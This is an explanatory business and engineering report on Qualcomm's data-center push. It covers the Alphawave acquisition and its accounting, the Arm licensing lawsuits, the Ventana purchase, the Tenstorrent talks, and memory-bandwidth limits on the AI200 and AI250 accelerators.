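Each lane therefore sends 106.25 billion symbols a second to carry 212.5 gigabits. Eight lanes carry 1,700 gigabits, of which 1,600 are the customer's data. The bit pairs are ordered so that neighboring levels differ in only one bit. If noise pushes a symbol up or down by one level, the receiver gets one bit wrong instead of two. With PAM4, the gaps between levels are only a third as wide as with two levels, so it takes less noise to cause an error. Engineers accept this drawback because a two-level signal would have to change twice as fast, and copper weakens fast signals more than slow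 ones.

The transmitter sends each symbol for 9.4 trillionths of a second. The signal moves about two millimeters along the copper in that time, so a one-meter cable holds around 500 symbols at once. The copper blurs each symbol into the ones behind it, connectors reflect part of the signal, and nearby lanes interfere. The transmitter compensates for some of this in advance by exaggerating the changes between signal levels.

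The receiver has to correct the distortion from the cable. Suppose each symbol leaves 40% of its voltage behind in the next one. If the transmitter sends +3 and then −1, the leftover is +1.2, and the second symbol arrives as +0.2. The nearest level is +1, so a simple receiver would read the wrong bits. A better receiver measures how the cable distorts the signal, subtracts the 1.2 and gets −1. Real receivers have to do this for many earlier symbols and keep adjusting as the cable's temperature changes.

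The link has no separate clock wire, so the receiver uses changes in the signal to work out when to measure each symbol. It then turns the signal levels back into bits, gathers them into wide groups for the chip's internal wires, and corrects the remaining errors. With Ethernet's usual scheme, it can correct up to 15 damaged ten-bit groups in each block of 544.

Engineers check a link by drawing thousands of received symbols on top of one another. The clear spaces between the lines look like eyes, and a PAM4 signal has three of them, stacked vertically. A taller eye means the link can tolerate more noise, and a wider one means it can tolerate more timing error.

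At these speeds copper cables work only over a few meters. For longer distances, an optical module converts the signal into light and sends it through glass fiber, and a module at the other end converts it back. A signal processor in the module cleans up the data. PAM4 also works with light, using four levels of brightness. Over several kilometers, operators may need coherent optics, which also encode data in other properties of the light wave. In March 2025 Alphawave launched PAM4 and coherent signal processors for links of 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits a second. The coherent version was designed to connect AI systems in different buildings over distances of up to 20 kilometers.

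### What Alphawave sold

Alphawave's oldest business was licensing chip designs to other companies, which built them into their own chips. It had more than 240 of these designs, for functions such as SerDes links and memory connections. A SerDes is hard to design because it has to detect tiny voltage differences next to noisy digital circuits, and engineers have to adapt it for each new manufacturing process. Alphawave made test chips to prove that its designs worked before customers used them.

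Alphawave also designed whole chips to order. Customers could hand over the work at several stages, according to *Alphawave Semi, Custom Silicon*, a page from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures many of the world's most advanced chips. A customer with few chip engineers could bring a written specification. One with a larger team could bring code describing the circuit's behavior, a list of its components and connections, or a finished layout ready for manufacturing. Alphawave owned no factories, so it arranged production with companies such as TSMC and Samsung.

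Its newest business was chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package to work as a larger one. Manufacturing equipment can't print a single chip larger than about 858 square millimeters, and the biggest AI chips have reached that limit. Large chips also waste silicon. If a wafer has an average of one defect per ten square centimeters, about 45% of eight-square-centimeter chips will have no defects, compared with 82% of two-square-centimeter chips. A manufacturer that discards every defective chip would use about 18 square centimeters of silicon for each good large chip, but about 10 for four good small ones.

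The links between chiplets take up space and power, and the package costs more to assemble. In return, a customer can order the accelerator in the newest and most expensive process and take the links from a proven older design. Alphawave offered chiplets for external links and memory, and in June 2024 it announced a CPU chiplet based on Arm's Neoverse designs. Many of its chiplets used UCIe, an open standard that should let chiplets from different companies work together.

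### Alphawave's finances before the sale

Alphawave was growing in the markets that Qualcomm wanted, but it was losing money and its debts were rising (Alphawave Semi, 2025, results for 2024; Alphawave Semi, *Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2025*, 2025).

| | 2023 | 2024 | First half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $321.7 million | $307.6 million | $103.0 million |
| Operating loss | $19.4 million | $32.8 million | $172.8 million |
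| New orders | $383.9 million | $515.5 million | $159.4 million |
| Net debt at end of period | $119.1 million | $171.9 million | $231.4 million |

Alphawave's custom-chip business was still at an early stage. Licenses and engineering fees made up 84% of the company's revenue in 2024, and royalties and chip sales made up the other 16%. Chip sales had fallen because Alphawave was winding down low-margin work that came with OpenFive, a custom-chip company it had bought in 2022. It expected its newer designs to start going into production in 2025.

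Alphawave's operating loss for the first half of 2025 includes $44.1 million in costs of the sale to Qualcomm and about $50 million in write-downs, including $19.7 million that one customer was unlikely to pay. Without these items, the underlying business would still have lost about $79 million.

Alphawave also wrote down $19.8 million related to warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. It had given warrants to a large North American hyperscaler, presumably to encourage orders. The write-down suggests that Alphawave no longer expected enough business from a warrant holder to justify the cost of the warrants.

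Investors also had reason to question the quality of Alphawave's revenue. At the end of 2024 it had recorded $95.7 million of revenue that it had not yet billed, equal to 31% of that year's sales. This is common in long engineering projects, but it means reported sales can far exceed the cash collected. In 2024 Alphawave also had to replace nearly $50 million of revenue that had come from WiseWave, a joint venture in China. Alphawave gave away its stake in WiseWave on 7 June 2025, two days before it agreed to the sale to Qualcomm, and did not expect WiseWave to pay its remaining bills.

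By the middle of 2025, Alphawave depended on the sale. Its lenders had temporarily stopped testing whether it met the financial conditions of its loans. The directors warned that if revenue was 16% below plan and the sale did not close by the end of the year, the company might fail those tests when they resumed. The directors believed the lenders would agree to another extension, but still reported a "material uncertainty" about whether Alphawave could stay in business.

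### The offer and the vote

Qualcomm announced on 1 April 2025 that it might make an offer for Alphawave. British takeover rules then gave it 28 days to make a firm offer or withdraw, unless the deadline was extended. The two companies announced five extensions, according to Qualcomm's list of offer documents, and reached an agreement on 9 June.

Qualcomm and Alphawave set out the terms in *Recommended Acquisition of Alphawave IP Group plc by Aqua Acquisition Sub LLC* (2025). Shareholders could take $2.48 (then worth 183 pence) in cash for each share, which valued Alphawave at about $2.4 billion. The cash offer was 96% above the share price before Qualcomm announced its interest, but only 59% above the average of the previous six months, because the shares had recently fallen. Qualcomm was paying nearly eight times Alphawave's 2024 revenue.

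Instead of cash, shareholders could choose 0.01662 of a Qualcomm share for each Alphawave share, or securities they could later exchange for Qualcomm shares. Alphawave's chief executive, Tony Pialis, and two other large shareholders, Rajeevan Mahadevan and Jonathan Rogers, committed to taking the exchangeable securities. Together they held 34.5% of the company. Alphawave's board recommended the cash offer and left shareholders to judge the alternatives.

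Shareholders approved the sale by 5 August, and the British government cleared it under its national security law. Alliance News' *Alphawave says key regulatory approvals received for Qualcomm takeover* (2025) reported that the waiting period under US merger rules ended on 22 October and Canada's on 14 November. Germany cleared the sale later that month, which left only South Korea's approval outstanding. A London court approved the sale on 16 December, and it took effect two days later, as Alphawave and Qualcomm (2025) announced.

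The companies had expected to complete the purchase in the first quarter of 2026, so Qualcomm (2025) described it as about a quarter early. The timing was important for Alphawave because its directors had warned about its loans if the sale continued past December.

### What Qualcomm paid, and what goodwill means

Although the main offer was in cash, Qualcomm paid mostly in shares. According to its quarterly filing for June 2026, the price was $2.3 billion, including $1.8 billion for about 11 million Qualcomm shares and $301 million in cash. Alphawave shareholders probably favored the share option because Qualcomm's stock had risen. That option was worth more than the cash offer of $2.48 per Alphawave share whenever Qualcomm traded above $149, and the values in the filing imply a price of around $168 at completion. At that price, shareholders who chose Qualcomm shares received about $2.80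 for each Alphawave share, an eighth more than those who took cash.

The price excludes part of the $746 million in exchangeable shares that the executives received. Qualcomm counted only $453 million of that as payment for the company. The executives must work for four more years to earn the other $293 million, so Qualcomm will record that part as pay. Including it brings the total cost to nearly $2.6 billion. Qualcomm's offer documents include a clawback agreement with each of the three men, which presumably lets Qualcomm take back shares if they leave early.

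A buyer has to divide the purchase price among the things it acquired. It estimates a fair value for each asset it can identify, such as cash, equipment and finished technology, and subtracts the debts it takes on. Whatever remains of the price is goodwill. For Alphawave, Qualcomm's preliminary calculation was:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Intangible assets, mostly finished technology | $239 million |
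| Research still in progress | $107 million |
| Cash and other assets | $339 million |
| Debts and other liabilities | −$621 million |
| **Identifiable assets after debts** | **$64 million** |
| **Goodwill** | **$2,210 million** |
| **Purchase price** | **$2,274 million** |

Goodwill, at $2.2 billion, is 97% of the price. Qualcomm attributes it mainly to Alphawave's workforce and to the extra sales it expects. Accounting rules don't allow a buyer to list a team of engineers as an asset, so their value ends up in goodwill. Alphawave's large debts also raise the percentage, because they cancel out most of the assets that Qualcomm could identify.

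The finished technology accounts for only about a tenth of the price, and Qualcomm will write it down over roughly five years as newer designs replace it. If the engineers leave or the new products don't sell, Qualcomm will have little else of value from the purchase. The four-year condition on the executives' shares therefore matters, though it covers only a few people out of more than a thousand.

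Qualcomm assigned all of this goodwill to its data-center business as a whole. Instead of reducing goodwill by a fixed amount each year, it must regularly check whether that business is still worth at least its recorded value, and record a loss if it isn't. Strong results from other data-center products could offset a disappointing result from Alphawave, so the absence of a write-down will be weak evidence that the purchase was a success.

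### Alphawave inside Qualcomm

After the purchase, Alphawave co-founder Pialis took charge of Qualcomm's data-center business. TechInsights (2026) read the appointment as a sign that Alphawave's leaders would have a large part in Qualcomm's long-term plans. Pialis knows the customers, since Alphawave already sold to hyperscalers, but Qualcomm's data-center target for fiscal 2029 is about 50 times Alphawave's 2024 revenue.

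Qualcomm could have licensed SerDes designs without buying Alphawave. Ownership lets Qualcomm's engineers design the links and processors together, for example to save power or fit more links along the edge of a chip. It also helps Qualcomm compete for custom chip orders. Broadcom and Marvell, two of the largest suppliers in that market, have their own SerDes designs, and a customer may prefer a supplier that can fix a faulty link itself.

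Qualcomm may also lose some of Alphawave's 81 paying customers, a figure from the first half of 2025, because they may hesitate to buy a vital part of their chips from a competitor. Alphawave's new orders for licenses and engineering work fell 47% in that half from a year earlier. The company blamed uncertainty about the takeover, and its directors' pessimistic scenario included further difficulty winning business from certain customers. Some buyers may only have been waiting to see who would own the company, and the year-earlier period was unusually strong. Even so, the drop is a warning for Qualcomm's later purchase of Modular, whose software also has to appeal to customers of Qualcomm's competitors.

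Qualcomm has since added both the links and the custom-chip service to its data-center product range. In April 2026 its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said that a custom-chip project for a leading hyperscaler was on track (Qualcomm, 2026). An advanced chip usually takes two years or more to design and manufacture, so work on this one probably began before Qualcomm owned Alphawave. Alphawave's engineers may have helped finish it, but projects that start after December 2025 will better show what they add.

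## Ventana, the dispute with Arm and the Tenstorrent talks

The links and custom chips that Qualcomm acquired with Alphawave still need a CPU to direct the work. Qualcomm designs its own CPU cores (the parts of a processor that carry out a program's commands), but they use Arm's instruction set, so Qualcomm needs Arm's permission to sell them. The two companies have been in court since 2022. In December 2025 Qualcomm bought Ventana, which designs CPUs for the open RISC-V standard, and in 2026 it reportedly discussed buying Tenstorrent, which also designs RISC-V CPUs.

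### What an Arm license allows

Each instruction set encodes a CPU's commands in its own patterns of bits. For example, the command to add the numbers in storage slots 1 and 2 and put the result in slot 3 is 8B020023 on a 64-bit Arm chip and 002081B3 on a RISC-V chip, written in base 16. An app consists of millions of such codes, so an app for Arm phones won't run on a RISC-V chip until its developer recompiles it or other software translates it.

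Arm sells two main types of license. A core license gives a chip company a finished CPU design to put into its chips. An architecture license lets the company design its own core, as long as it carries out Arm's instructions correctly. Under either license, the company typically pays an upfront fee and a royalty on each chip. Royalties are usually lower under an architecture license because Arm has done less of the work. The holder can also try to build a faster core than the Arm designs its competitors use.

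Qualcomm uses both Arm and RISC-V, but most of its $37 billion of chip revenue in fiscal 2026 came from products with Arm cores. It can't switch quickly to RISC-V, because its customers' software would have to change too. This gives Arm a strong position in royalty negotiations with Qualcomm. Arm also sells finished cores that compete with the ones Qualcomm designs.

The holder of an architecture license also depends on Arm for technical help. A core must give the right result for every instruction, but engineers cannot test every possible input. A 64-bit addition alone has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, which would take about 10²² years to check at a billion a second. Engineers instead rely on carefully chosen tests, including a set that Arm supplies to its licensees. If Arm's tests arrive late or incomplete, a mistake may reach the finished chip, where it is very expensive to fix.

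### Nuvia and Arm's lawsuit

Former Apple chip engineers founded Nuvia in 2019 to make server CPUs, and the company had its own architecture license from Arm. Qualcomm bought Nuvia in 2021 for about $1.4 billion and had it work on PC processors first. That work produced Oryon, the family of CPU cores that Qualcomm used in its Snapdragon X PC processors and later in its best phone chips.

Arm sued Qualcomm in August 2022. It argued that Nuvia's license could not pass to a new owner without Arm's consent, and that Qualcomm had to destroy the core designs Nuvia had made under that license. Qualcomm replied that its own architecture license covered them. Nuvia had agreed to higher royalties than Qualcomm had, so which license applied also affected how much Arm would earn from each chip.

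In December 2024 a federal jury in Delaware decided that Qualcomm's own license covered the chips. The jurors could not agree whether Nuvia had broken its license, but in September 2025 the judge ruled for Qualcomm on that claim as well. Arm said it would appeal.

Arm also tried to end Qualcomm's license to design its own Arm processors, according to The Executive Brief's *Qualcomm weighs a $8B-$10B Tenstorrent buy to accelerate RISC-V AI chips*. Arm gave 60 days' notice in October 2024 and withdrew it early in 2025. Without the license, Qualcomm might have had to stop selling Oryon chips or go back to Arm's finished cores, which would have taken years of redesign.

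### Qualcomm's lawsuit and the $2 verdict

Qualcomm had filed a separate suit against Arm in April 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Qualcomm wins architecture breach verdict against Arm but gets just $2*, it accused Arm of withholding software patches and tests for its processors and of refusing to offer commercially reasonable license terms. Qualcomm also said Arm's conduct had complicated its negotiations with customers, including Meta. Arm disputed this account and argued that Qualcomm had not proved significant financial harm.

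The court set the trial for 5 October 2026. The jury reached its verdict on 13 October, and both companies declared victory. The jury found that Arm had broken the license agreement and intentionally interfered with Qualcomm's business relationship with Meta. EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Wins Two Claims Against Arm, but Jury Awards Just $2* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $1 for each of these findings and rejected Qualcomm's other four claims.

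A jury awards a token sum such as $2 when someone has broken an agreement but the other side has not proved a measurable loss. Diaz (2026), in *Qualcomm awarded $2 in battle against Arm*, dates the interference to 2024. Meta has since ordered Qualcomm's C1000 server CPU, so Arm's interference did not drive that customer away permanently, and a large loss would have been hard to prove.

The verdict may still be worth far more than $2. The judge could suspend Qualcomm's royalty payments for five years, according to Tom's Hardware. As a hypothetical example, a company that owed 50 cents on each of 300 million chips a year would save $750 million over five years. Diaz expects the companies to return to court.

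Even without a suspension, Arm now has a reason to be more careful about withholding technical help, since a second jury might judge the harm differently. But Qualcomm still needs a license from Arm to sell Oryon chips, and a court victory over the present agreement won't determine what Qualcomm pays under the next one.

### What Ventana had designed

Ventana Micro Systems, founded in 2018 in Cupertino, California, designed RISC-V CPUs for data centers. Its main product was a chiplet, the Veyron V2. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires RISC-V Player Ventana* gives its main specifications:

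| Feature | Veyron V2 |
|---|---|
| Cores per chiplet | Up to 32 |
| Clock speed | Up to 3.85 GHz |
| Fast memory for each core | Up to 1.5 megabytes |
| Fast memory shared by all cores | 128 megabytes |
| Width of the vector unit | 512 bits |
| AI arithmetic per core | 0.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second for each GHz |

The vector unit applies one instruction to many numbers at once, such as 64 numbers of 8 bits each. Every core also has a small accelerator for matrix multiplication. With all 32 cores at full speed, a chiplet could in theory carry out about 62 trillion operations a second. That is about 1.5 times the speed of the NPU on Arduino's VENTUNO Q board, but a data-center GPU can carry out thousands of trillions. A Veyron server could run small AI models by itself but would need separate accelerators for large ones.

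These are design figures. Ventana had planned to have chips in the second half of 2024, but the date slipped to early 2026, after the sale to Qualcomm. NAND Research found little evidence of how the designs would perform in customers' everyday use. Ventana had also previewed a faster successor, the Veyron V3, with a clock speed of up to 4.2 GHz and support for an 8-bit number format that many AI models use.

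Qualcomm did not disclose the price, but it was probably not high, because Ventana was a small, late company with an unproven product. Qualcomm was likely most interested in its engineers. Few people have designed fast RISC-V cores, because most RISC-V chips so far have been simple controllers. Qualcomm has put such controllers in its phone chips since the Snapdragon 865.

### What RISC-V permits

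A company can build a RISC-V chip without paying a royalty for the instruction set or asking anyone to approve its design. It still has to design or license a core, which costs about as much as it would for Arm. The larger difference is that nobody can cancel a company's right to use RISC-V, and that a designer can add new instructions without waiting for Arm to adopt them.

Suppose a hyperscaler's servers spend 30% of their CPU time on one step of a compression method. If a custom instruction made that step ten times as fast, the servers would need 27% less CPU time for the same work. The hyperscaler writes and compiles its own software, so it can use the new instruction as soon as the chips arrive.

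The same freedom is much less useful in a phone or PC. Independent developers write most of the apps, and they won't rewrite them for a command that works only on one company's chips. Even a standard RISC-V chip would have much less software available than an Arm chip. The RISC-V community has tried to reduce this problem with profiles, which are lists of commands that every chip in a class must support. The Veyron V2 follows a profile called RVA23, so an operating system compiled for RVA23 should run on it and on other makers' chips that follow the same profile.

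NAND Research therefore expects no early effect on Qualcomm's phones and PCs. It sees the best opening in connected devices, where customers care more about price and reliable supply than the instruction set. For example, a pump maker that buys a finished sensor module may not know which instruction set its processor uses.

### A hedge, with Arm cores still in the server chip

NAND Research also describes the purchase as insurance against Arm. If Arm demands higher royalties or tries again to cancel the license, Qualcomm can threaten to move some of its products to RISC-V. The threat is weaker for phones than for sensor chips. Qualcomm could probably move a sensor chip within a few years, but Arm knows that suddenly switching its phone chips would hurt Qualcomm more than it would hurt Arm.

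Qualcomm said the Ventana team would complement its work on both RISC-V and Oryon "across all businesses", but named no product or date. NAND Research took this to mean that Qualcomm would continue developing Ventana's designs alongside Oryon, but Qualcomm did not promise in its announcement to finish the Veyron chips. Ventana's chief executive, Balaji Baktha, said his team would contribute its RISC-V expertise to Oryon.

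One way to do that would be a version of Oryon that runs RISC-V instructions. Much of a fast core works in nearly the same way for Arm and RISC-V, including the circuits that predict which instruction comes next and those that fetch data before the program needs it. Engineers would have to replace the part that decodes instructions, adapt other parts to RISC-V's rules, and test the whole core again.

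The C1000, the server CPU that Qualcomm announced in June 2026, uses Arm-based Oryon cores. Qualcomm left the server CPU market in 2018 after its earlier Arm chips failed to sell, and its return depends on Arm for at least the first generation. Qualcomm may still have bought Ventana as a hedge, because a new server CPU takes several years to develop and it had owned Ventana for only six months when it announced the C1000. Ventana could give Qualcomm an alternative to Arm later, but it offers little protection if a new dispute begins while customers are waiting for the C1000.

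### What Tenstorrent makes

Tenstorrent would have given Qualcomm a second team with RISC-V CPU designs, along with a working AI accelerator business. Three engineers founded the company in 2016. Its chief executive is now Jim Keller, one of the best-known chip designers, who has held senior engineering jobs at AMD, Apple, Tesla and Intel.

Tenstorrent sells AI hardware ranging from single cards to groups of server racks, and publishes its software as open source. It also licenses its AI and CPU designs to companies that make their own chips. Its main server, Galaxy, contains 32 of its Blackhole accelerators and starts at $110,000, according to 快科技's *Zen架构之父回应收购传闻* (2026). That is about $3,400 per accelerator, including a share of the rest of the server.

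Blackhole's price is low partly because it uses the kind of memory found in graphics cards. Most data-center GPUs use stacked memory, which is faster but costs much more. Tenstorrent makes up for the slower memory by spreading a model over many cheap chips.

A language model needs memory for its weights and for the KV cache, which holds data about the conversation so far. If a model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, a conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up 3.3 gigabytes, and 100 such conversations take up 328 gigabytes. Divided among the 32 chips of a Galaxy server, that is about 10 gigabytes per chip, far too much for the small, fast memory inside an ordinary chip. Keller told EE Times that Tenstorrent keeps the cache in the main memory attached to the chips that produce the answers, as Mujtaba reports in *Jim Keller Says Cerebras IPO Was Helpful*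 (2026). Some competitors have built separate hardware to store it.

Mujtaba also repeats the claim that a customer could replace a $100 million order from Nvidia with about $20 million of Tenstorrent equipment. This is a seller's comparison, and the saving will depend on the model and on how well the customer's software runs on the new chips.

### The reported offer and the doubts about it

Bloomberg's *AI Chip Startup Tenstorrent Is Said to Draw Interest From Rivals* (2026) reported on 18 May that Tenstorrent had talked to Intel and Qualcomm about a possible takeover. On 15 June The Information, citing one person with direct knowledge, reported that Qualcomm and Tenstorrent were discussing a price of $8 billion to $10 billion. Reuters wrote in *Qualcomm in talks to buy Tenstorrent, The Information reports* that it could not verify the story. It added that the price might change and might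 include payments that depended on Tenstorrent meeting certain goals.

Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought buying Tenstorrent would strengthen Qualcomm in CPUs, custom accelerators and servers, and reduce its reliance on Arm, according to TMGM's *Bernstein Analyzes Potential Qualcomm Acquisition of Tenstorrent*. But Qualcomm already had its own data-center accelerators, based on the NPU design in its phones, and had bought Ventana's CPU designs six months earlier. If it had bought Tenstorrent, it would have had to maintain two competing accelerator designs, with separate software, or abandon one of them.

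Bernstein questioned the price, and the available figures support its doubts. Investors valued Tenstorrent at $2.6 billion in 2024. In June 2026 the company was preparing 1,000 Galaxy servers, and customers had reserved half of them. At the starting price, the entire batch would bring in $110 million, a little over 1% of the reported offer. Tenstorrent also earns money from licenses and larger systems, but a buyer would have been paying almost entirely for future growth.

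Bernstein's other concern was that Keller and his engineers might leave. Many of Nuvia's engineers left Qualcomm after collecting their retention payments. Nuvia still gave Qualcomm the Oryon cores, so the departures did not make that purchase a failure. The risk would have been greater with Tenstorrent, because the price was several times higher and Keller has changed employers often.

### How the talks ended

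Qualcomm did not buy Tenstorrent. In late June, Keller confirmed that he had met the chief executives of Intel and Qualcomm and said he hoped for "a big deal", mainly to license Tenstorrent's RISC-V CPU designs. But at an event in Tokyo in early July, he denied that there had been any acquisition talks with Qualcomm, according to *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely* (Farooque, 2026).

On 19 October Tenstorrent announced that it had raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion. Keller told Bloomberg that the company had chosen to raise money instead of selling itself (Dina, *Tenstorrent raises $1.5B at $6.2B valuation after takeover talks*, 2026). A sale had evidently been an option, so his July denial is hard to accept unless he meant that formal negotiations with Qualcomm had never begun. Neither company has said whether Qualcomm made an offer.

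The new valuation is another reason to doubt the reported price. The $6.2 billion includes the $1.5 billion of new cash, so investors valued the existing business at $4.7 billion, about half of the $8–10 billion Qualcomm had supposedly discussed. Buyers usually pay extra for full control of a company, though rarely that much. Perhaps much of the reported price depended on future results, or Qualcomm never offered it.

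Qualcomm could still license Tenstorrent's CPU designs without buying the company. Keller said in June that this was the deal he wanted. Dina names Samsung and LG among Tenstorrent's licensees, but not Qualcomm.

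## Qualcomm's own data-center chips

Qualcomm needs its own data-center products to make use of Alphawave's links and Ventana's CPU engineers. As of December 2026, it has one new accelerator that customers can test, the AI200. It has announced two more accelerators, the AI250 and AI300, and a server CPU, the C1000, for 2027 and 2028. Qualcomm had tried to enter the data-center market twice before.

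### Centriq and the Cloud AI 100

Centriq was a server CPU with up to 48 Arm cores that Qualcomm designed itself. It went on sale in November 2017, when Intel supplied nearly all server CPUs and developers wrote most server software for Intel's instruction set. Customers had to recompile and retest their programs before Centriq could save them money or electricity. Qualcomm, which was also cutting costs while Broadcom tried to take it over, gave up on Centriq in 2018. In November 2018, Amazon introduced its own Arm server chip, Graviton. Arm processors are now common in large data centers, so software will be a much smaller obstacle for the C1000.

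Qualcomm unveiled its Cloud AI 100 accelerator in 2019 and sold it as a card for ordinary servers. It scored well for energy efficiency in MLPerf, a standard industry benchmark, particularly on image recognition. But language models soon became too large for it to run quickly. The largest version, the Ultra, has 128 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 548 gigabytes a second, according to Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale*. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on the card, but reading them all for each token takes about an eighth of a second, so a single user gets fewer than eight tokens a second.

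The first large deployment of the AI100 came more than six years after its unveiling, when the Saudi AI company HUMAIN installed 1,024 of the chips, Ferreira writes in *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*. He suspects that HUMAIN took the old design because newer accelerators had long waiting lists.

### The AI200

Qualcomm announced the AI200 in October 2025. It runs trained models and uses a data-center version of Hexagon, the NPU in Qualcomm's phone chips. According to NAND Research's *Qualcomm AI200 & AI250*, Qualcomm gets more memory and faster inference by giving up some of the flexibility that lets GPUs handle both training and inference.

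Each card has 768 gigabytes of LPDDR5X, the low-power memory found in phones. It costs less per gigabyte than high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory on most data-center GPUs. A rack holds 56 cards and 43 terabytes of memory, according to Qualcomm's *AI200*, though another Qualcomm page gives 38.6 terabytes without explaining the difference. Cards within a rack connect through PCIe 6, the standard connection for plugging cards into a computer, and racks connect to each other through Ethernet. A full rack can draw 140 kilowatts, so Qualcomm cools it mainly with liquid piped to the chips.

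Qualcomm's *Building AI inference that scales* (March 2026) presented a 350-billion-parameter model running on a single card. The card's memory is large enough for a model of that size, but slow for it. The rack's total memory bandwidth of 414 terabytes a second is 7.4 terabytes a second per card. At one byte per weight, a model of this size that uses all its weights for every token could produce at most 21 tokens a second for one user. Qualcomm also said the card supports models of up to a trillion parameters, with a footnote specifying 16-bit weights. A trillion such weights would fill 2,000 gigabytes, so the model would need three cards.

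Counterpoint Research's *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026) counts the memory as an advantage because suppliers already make it in large amounts. The shortage that cut Qualcomm's phone sales weakens this advantage. One AI200 rack contains as much memory as about 3,600 phones with 12 gigabytes each, so Qualcomm's data-center business will compete for memory with its own phone customers.

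### Whether AI200 deliveries have begun

When Qualcomm announced the AI200, it said shipments would start in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025). By June 2026, Qualcomm was sending early units to customers for testing, according to Counterpoint Research, which expected the first deployments in the second half of the year.

The clearest later evidence is WebWire's 17 November announcement, *Qualcomm and Cirrascale Collaborate to Advance Next-Generation, Energy-Efficient AI Inference*, which states that selected customers of Cirrascale, an American cloud company, can now evaluate the AI200 on their own models and then move directly to regular use. The hardware is therefore working outside Qualcomm, but a trial for selected customers is far from mass deployment.

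Other evidence of AI200 shipments is less clear. In August Adobe moved some work to HUMAIN's data centers, on systems that Qualcomm's *Adobe becomes first global software company to migrate AI workloads* (2026) describes as "accelerated by Qualcomm". Adobe may be using the older Cloud AI 100, which HUMAIN already had. *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion* (Baburajan K, 2026) reports that Qualcomm expects data-center revenue of at least $650 million in the December 2026 quarter. That forecast covers the whole data-center business, including custom chips and links, so it doesn't show how many AI200 racks Qualcomm is delivering. Qualcomm has probably shipped some AI200 systems, but it had not announced a large completed installation by early December.

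### Why generating text depends on memory speed

A language model handles a request in two stages that strain the hardware differently. The first stage, called prefill, processes the user's prompt. Because the whole prompt is available at once, the accelerator can read each weight once and use it 2,000 times for a 2,000-token prompt, so arithmetic speed is usually the limit.

The model then generates the answer in a stage called decode. Each new token depends on the previous one, so the accelerator can't compute them in parallel. For a single user, it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads, so its arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory.

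Dividing the bandwidths that Qualcomm gives for its cards by the 70 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example gives these upper limits:

| Card | Memory bandwidth | Time to read 70 GB | Most tokens a second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud AI 100 Ultra | 0.55 TB/s | 128 ms | 8 |
| AI200 | 7.4 TB/s | 9.5 ms | 105 |
| AI250 | 133 TB/s | 0.53 ms | 1,900 |
| AI300 | About 400 TB/s | 0.18 ms | 5,700 |

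People read at perhaps five to ten tokens a second, so 105 is plenty for a chat. Higher speeds matter more for AI agents, which may generate tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and code before a person sees any result. Generating 20,000 tokens would take more than three minutes at the AI200's limit and about 11 seconds at the AI250's.

### How High Bandwidth Compute works

The AI250's 18-fold gain over the AI200 comes from a technology Qualcomm calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC). In a GPU with HBM, the memory stacks are next to the processor, and every weight has to travel from one to the other. Only so many connections fit along the chips' edges, and moving the data takes a lot of energy.

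With HBC, Qualcomm puts a computing chip directly under a stack of LPDDR memory. The layers are connected by vertical wires through the silicon, which can cover much of the chip's area instead of only its edge, and data travels a much shorter distance. The computing chip performs operations that need a lot of data but little arithmetic, and sends the results to the main processor.

Suppose one step of a model multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 one-byte weights. With HBM, all 67 megabytes of weights must travel to the processor. With computing under the memory, the processor sends the list to the stack and gets another list back. At two bytes per number, the two lists total 33 kilobytes, about 1/2,000 as much data.

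This is presumably why Qualcomm calls the 133 terabytes a second "effective" bandwidth. The figure seems to include data that the computing chips read from the memory above them, most of which never reaches the main processor. Prefill would gain much less, because it needs more arithmetic per byte and would still run mainly on the main processor.

TechRadar's *Qualcomm targets Nvidia, AMD, Huawei with Dragonfly AI accelerator rack* points out that computing next to memory isn't new. Samsung and SK hynix have both shown memory chips with built-in computing, but neither has displaced ordinary HBM. Qualcomm still has to show that it can make HBC in large numbers. Peddie says in *Qualcomm targets AI data centers* that chip designers will want details on heat, manufacturing yield, repair and memory supply, among other things.

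Heat is a problem because memory cells lose their charge faster when they are hot, and HBC puts a source of heat right underneath them. Yield is a problem because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If a stack had eight memory layers and each had a 99% chance of working after assembly, about 92% of stacks would work. Manufacturers can add spare circuits to rescue some of the faulty stacks, but the circuits take up space.

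Software is also a difficulty, because a compiler has to decide which operations to run under the memory and which to send to the main processor, and place each weight in the right stack beforehand. Poor choices would waste much of the extra bandwidth. SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) sums up its doubts about the announcement as "Big numbers, vague specs".

### What the estimate leaves out

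The limit of 1,900 tokens a second is based only on reading the weights, but the chip also has to read the KV cache, which stores data about the conversation so far. For the model in the Tenstorrent example, the cache for a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes. The chip then reads 103 gigabytes for each token, which lowers the AI250's limit to about 1,300 tokens a second.

Small delays also matter more as memory gets faster. A model has to finish each layer before it starts the next, so if starting and coordinating the work adds two microseconds per layer, a model with 80 layers takes an extra 0.16 milliseconds per token. That would slow the AI200 by less than 2%, but it would cut the AI250's speed by almost a quarter, to about 1,460 tokens a second. Real chips also rarely reach their full memory bandwidth.

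Serving many users together lowers the speed for each user but raises the total output. With 100 users, each with a 10,000-token conversation, the chip reads 398 gigabytes per pass: the weights once, plus all 100 caches. The AI250 could then generate at most 334 tokens a second for each user, or 33,400 in total. That would require about 4.7 quadrillion operations a second. Qualcomm's specifications for the AI250 don't list an arithmetic speed, so it's unclear whether the card could reach that speed.

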